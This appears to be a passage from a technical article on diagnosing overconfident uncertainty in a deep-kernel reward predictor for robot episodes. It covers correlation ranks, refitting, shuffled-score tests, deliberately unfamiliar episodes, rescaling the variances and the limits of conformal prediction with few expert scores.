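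Twenty scores can still expose severe overconfidence. On Boston, DKL's log-likelihood was as bad as if its standard deviation had been a twelfth of its typical error. If the errors were normally distributed, 95% intervals that narrow would contain only about 13% of scores, or about three in twenty. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect, since a predictor whose 95% intervals actually contain 80% of scores still has a 7% chance of capturing at least 19 out of 20.

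### The correlation matrix

Inspecting the learned correlations between episodes can reveal over-correlation directly. Ober and colleagues detected it by choosing two inputs and plotting how each correlated with every other input. For a reward predictor, one can list the most highly correlated pairs of episodes and ask the expert whether the episodes in each pair are alike.

An effective rank summarises the whole matrix in one number. A useful version, which statisticians also call the effective degrees of freedom, takes the noise into account:

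$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + s}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix $\hat{K}$ and $s$ is the noise ratio. At a noise ratio of 0.01, $r$ is 3.96 when the four episodes are unrelated, 1.99 when the kernel groups them by score, and 1.00 when they are identical. If the correlation between the two groups is 0.99, $r$ is 1.66, and lowering the noise ratio to 0.0001 raises it to 2.00. The formula can therefore detect groups that a plot of the correlations would not show.

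A low rank shows that the kernel has merged episodes, but not whether it should have. A kernel that groups episodes by whether the robot holds the cup has a rank of about 2, and so does one that groups them by the morning light. A rank close to the number of episodes isn't reassuring either, because it can mean that the kernel treats no episodes as similar.

The same calculation can also give each unscored episode's highest correlation with any scored episode. If that correlation is above 0.99 and the noise ratio is 0.01, the variance formula implies that the predictive variance is less than 3% of the signal variance. If this happens for nearly all of 2,000 varied recordings, the expert can hardly ever use the predictive variance to tell that an episode is unfamiliar.

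### Refitting from other starting points

Training ten networks from different random weights shows how much the predictions depend on chance. For each unscored episode, one can compare the spread of the ten predicted means with a typical network's standard deviation. In the earlier example, the network that relied on the cup and the one that relied on the light gave means 23 standard deviations apart, so at least one must have been badly overconfident.

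This check needs no extra scores and can cover every episode in the collection, but it misses mistakes that all the networks share. It also shouldn't be used to pick the run with the highest marginal likelihood, because that could favour the most over-correlated run.

### Refitting on shuffled scores

A third use of refitting is to shuffle the forty scores among the episodes and train again. The shuffled scores have no real connection with the recordings, so a sound predictor should give every new episode roughly the average score, with an error bar about as wide as the spread of the scores.

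A network that can group episodes arbitrarily will fail this test. In the four-episode example, it reaches the same loss of −5.30 no matter which two episodes get the good scores. If its error bars are also narrow after shuffling, narrow error bars on the real scores are not evidence that it has learned anything about the task.

A network that can memorise random scores may still find a genuine pattern when one exists, so failure does not prove that the real features are useless. For a fairer comparison, one can cross-validate the predictor on the real scores and on 19 shuffled versions, retraining it each time. If the scores had no connection with the recordings, the real scores would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the highest held-out log-likelihood. However, a predictor that relied on the light would still pass this test if the light coincided with success in the scored episodes.

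### Feature distances and input distances

One can detect feature collapse by comparing the distances between episodes before and after the network. Feature distances should be measured in units of the GP's length scale, because features that are far apart can still be highly correlated if the length scale is long. With forty scored and 2,000 unscored episodes, there are 80,000 scored–unscored pairs to compare. Pairs that are far apart as recordings but almost identical as features are suspicious.

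Van Amersfoort and colleagues made this comparison visually in their two-blob example. They also say that an earlier DKL design increased the risk of collapse by compressing its features to 25 dimensions, while DUE kept all 640.

Raw pixel distances would flag many harmless pairs, such as two identical actions half a second apart. Comparing a short list of physical measurements would work better. The expert could then watch the ten most suspicious pairs and decide whether the network has ignored something important. The check can't find a difference that the measurements also omit, such as a missing spoon.

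### Episodes that are deliberately unfamiliar

A predictor can do well on familiar episodes and still have unreliable error bars on unfamiliar ones. Lotfi and colleagues define good generalisation as giving high probability to withheld points "drawn from the same distribution" as the training data, and ordinary held-out episodes test only this. If light and success coincide in all of them, a predictor that relies on the light will get the same results as one that relies on the cup. The accurate CIFAR-10 model that could not recognise house numbers as unfamiliar would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

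An engineer can test this with episodes made to be unlike the predictor's training data, such as recordings with a new object, a moved camera or frames in reverse order. The predictive variances should generally be higher for these episodes than for ordinary unscored ones, and the AUROC can measure how well the variances separate the two groups. With ten episodes in each group, uninformative variances could easily give an AUROC anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. With 200 in each, that range narrows to 0.44 to 0.56. Since the test requires no expert scores, using the larger number may be practical.

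Staged failures are more informative. The engineer could film the robot dropping the cup in the morning light and setting it down safely in the evening. Because the outcomes are known, the engineer can anticipate the expert's scores and check the model's errors as well as its variances. A confident high score for the morning failure would reveal the shortcut. But staged episodes test only the kinds of novelty that someone has thought of, so a model that passes may still fail on others.

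### Error against the share deferred

An expert can check whether the widest error bars belong to the worst predictions by sorting the held-out episodes by predictive variance, removing the most uncertain 10%, 20% and so on, and plotting the RMSE of the rest. The RMSE should fall faster than when episodes are removed at random, as it did in DUE's medical test. Removing the episodes with the largest errors first gives a second curve, which shows the lowest RMSE any ranking could achieve.

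Small samples limit this check as well. With 20 held-out episodes, the first 10% removed is only two episodes. If one error dominates the RMSE, removing two episodes at random has a 10% chance of removing it, so one steep drop in the curve may be luck.

The curve depends only on the order of the variances, so a predictor whose standard deviations are all ten times too small has the same curve as a perfectly calibrated one. The held-out log-likelihood would reveal the wrong scale, so the two checks complement each other.

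### Rescaling the variances

When error bars are too narrow overall, the simplest correction is to multiply every predictive standard deviation by the same factor. The factor that maximises the log-likelihood is the root-mean-square of the held-out errors after dividing each one by its predicted standard deviation.

This can hide a failure as well as correct one. Suppose the kernel that groups episodes by score places 19 of 20 held-out episodes in the right group and places one failed episode with A and B. All 20 predictions have a standard deviation of 0.086, and the failed episode's score is 23 standard deviations from its prediction. But the other 19 scores lie inside their 95% intervals, so the coverage looks perfect before any correction.

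The average log-likelihood is −11.8, which does reveal the problem. The best correction multiplies every standard deviation by 5.2, to 0.45, and raises the log-likelihood to −0.61, better than the −1.42 of a predictor that has learned nothing. But the twenty error bars are still equal, so the expert has no more reason to check the failure than any other episode.

A more complex correction that uses only the stated uncertainty has the same weakness. Fixing a wrong ranking requires new information, such as different features or a second model.

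### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the estimates of any predictor into intervals with a guaranteed average coverage, even if the predictor's own error bars are wrong. The usual version works as follows:

1. Train the predictor on some of the scored episodes and set the other $n$ aside for calibration.
2. For each calibration episode, divide the absolute error by the predicted standard deviation.
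3. Sort the results and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest, $q$, where $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage.
4. Give each new episode the interval $\mu \pm q s$, where $\mu$ is its predicted score and $s$ its standard deviation.

The intervals then contain at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new scores, averaged over possible calibration sets. This guarantee requires the calibration episodes and the new episode to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn at random from one collection. The errors don't need to follow a normal distribution.

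For 95% coverage, $n$ must be at least 19, because with fewer episodes the required rank exceeds $n$ and the interval is infinite. An expert with 40 scores would therefore have at most 21 left for training.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many calibration sets, and the expert has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 19 calibration scores and a 95% target, coverage falls below 95% for 38% of calibration sets and below 90% for 14%. Even with 100 calibration scores and a 90% target, they find that about 46% of predictors have coverage below the target, and about 10% have coverage below 86%.

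They propose choosing a minimum coverage and a confidence of reaching it. By their formula, 19 calibration scores can guarantee about 85% coverage with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with the same confidence would take 59 scores, more than the expert has. The stronger guarantee usually requires wider intervals.

*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) reports that coverage varies widely between runs when the calibration set is small, and adds unlabelled data to the set to stabilise it. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) replaces the true labels with the model's own predictions. That would be risky for a collapsed reward predictor, since the calibration scores would contain the same confident mistakes as the predictions they are meant to test.

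*Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the standard guarantee also requires the user to fix the coverage level before seeing the data. An expert who tries 99%, 95% and 90% and keeps the level with the most convenient intervals loses the guarantee.

### Average coverage and unfamiliar episodes

Conformal prediction does not fix a wrong ranking either. Suppose the collapsed kernel places 10% of new episodes in the wrong group. With 19 calibration episodes, there is a 14% chance that none is misplaced. In that case, the calibrated intervals extend only 0.005 points either side of the prediction and miss every misplaced episode. Otherwise, they extend 2 points either side and contain both possible scores for every episode, so they are valid but useless. In both cases all the intervals have the same width, so they don't show which episodes are misplaced.

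Calibrating separately for each kind of episode would help if the kinds were known, but each kind would need its own 19 scores for a 95% target. Local methods instead give more weight to calibration episodes similar to the new one, but *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) finds that this worsens the instability of small samples, because only a few calibration points effectively contribute to each interval.

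The data in reward prediction can easily violate exchangeability. If the expert scores the episodes with the widest error bars, the scored episodes are not a random sample of the collection. If an agent then trains on the predicted rewards, its new episodes come from a different distribution.

Extensions for such shifts typically weight each calibration episode by how much more common its kind is among the new episodes. They can't help when the calibration set has no examples resembling a new kind of failure. The expert can restore exchangeability by scoring a random sample of the agent's new episodes and calibrating again on that sample. At five minutes per episode, scoring the minimum of 19 would take about 95 minutes, and the expert would have to repeat this whenever further training changed the agent's behaviour.
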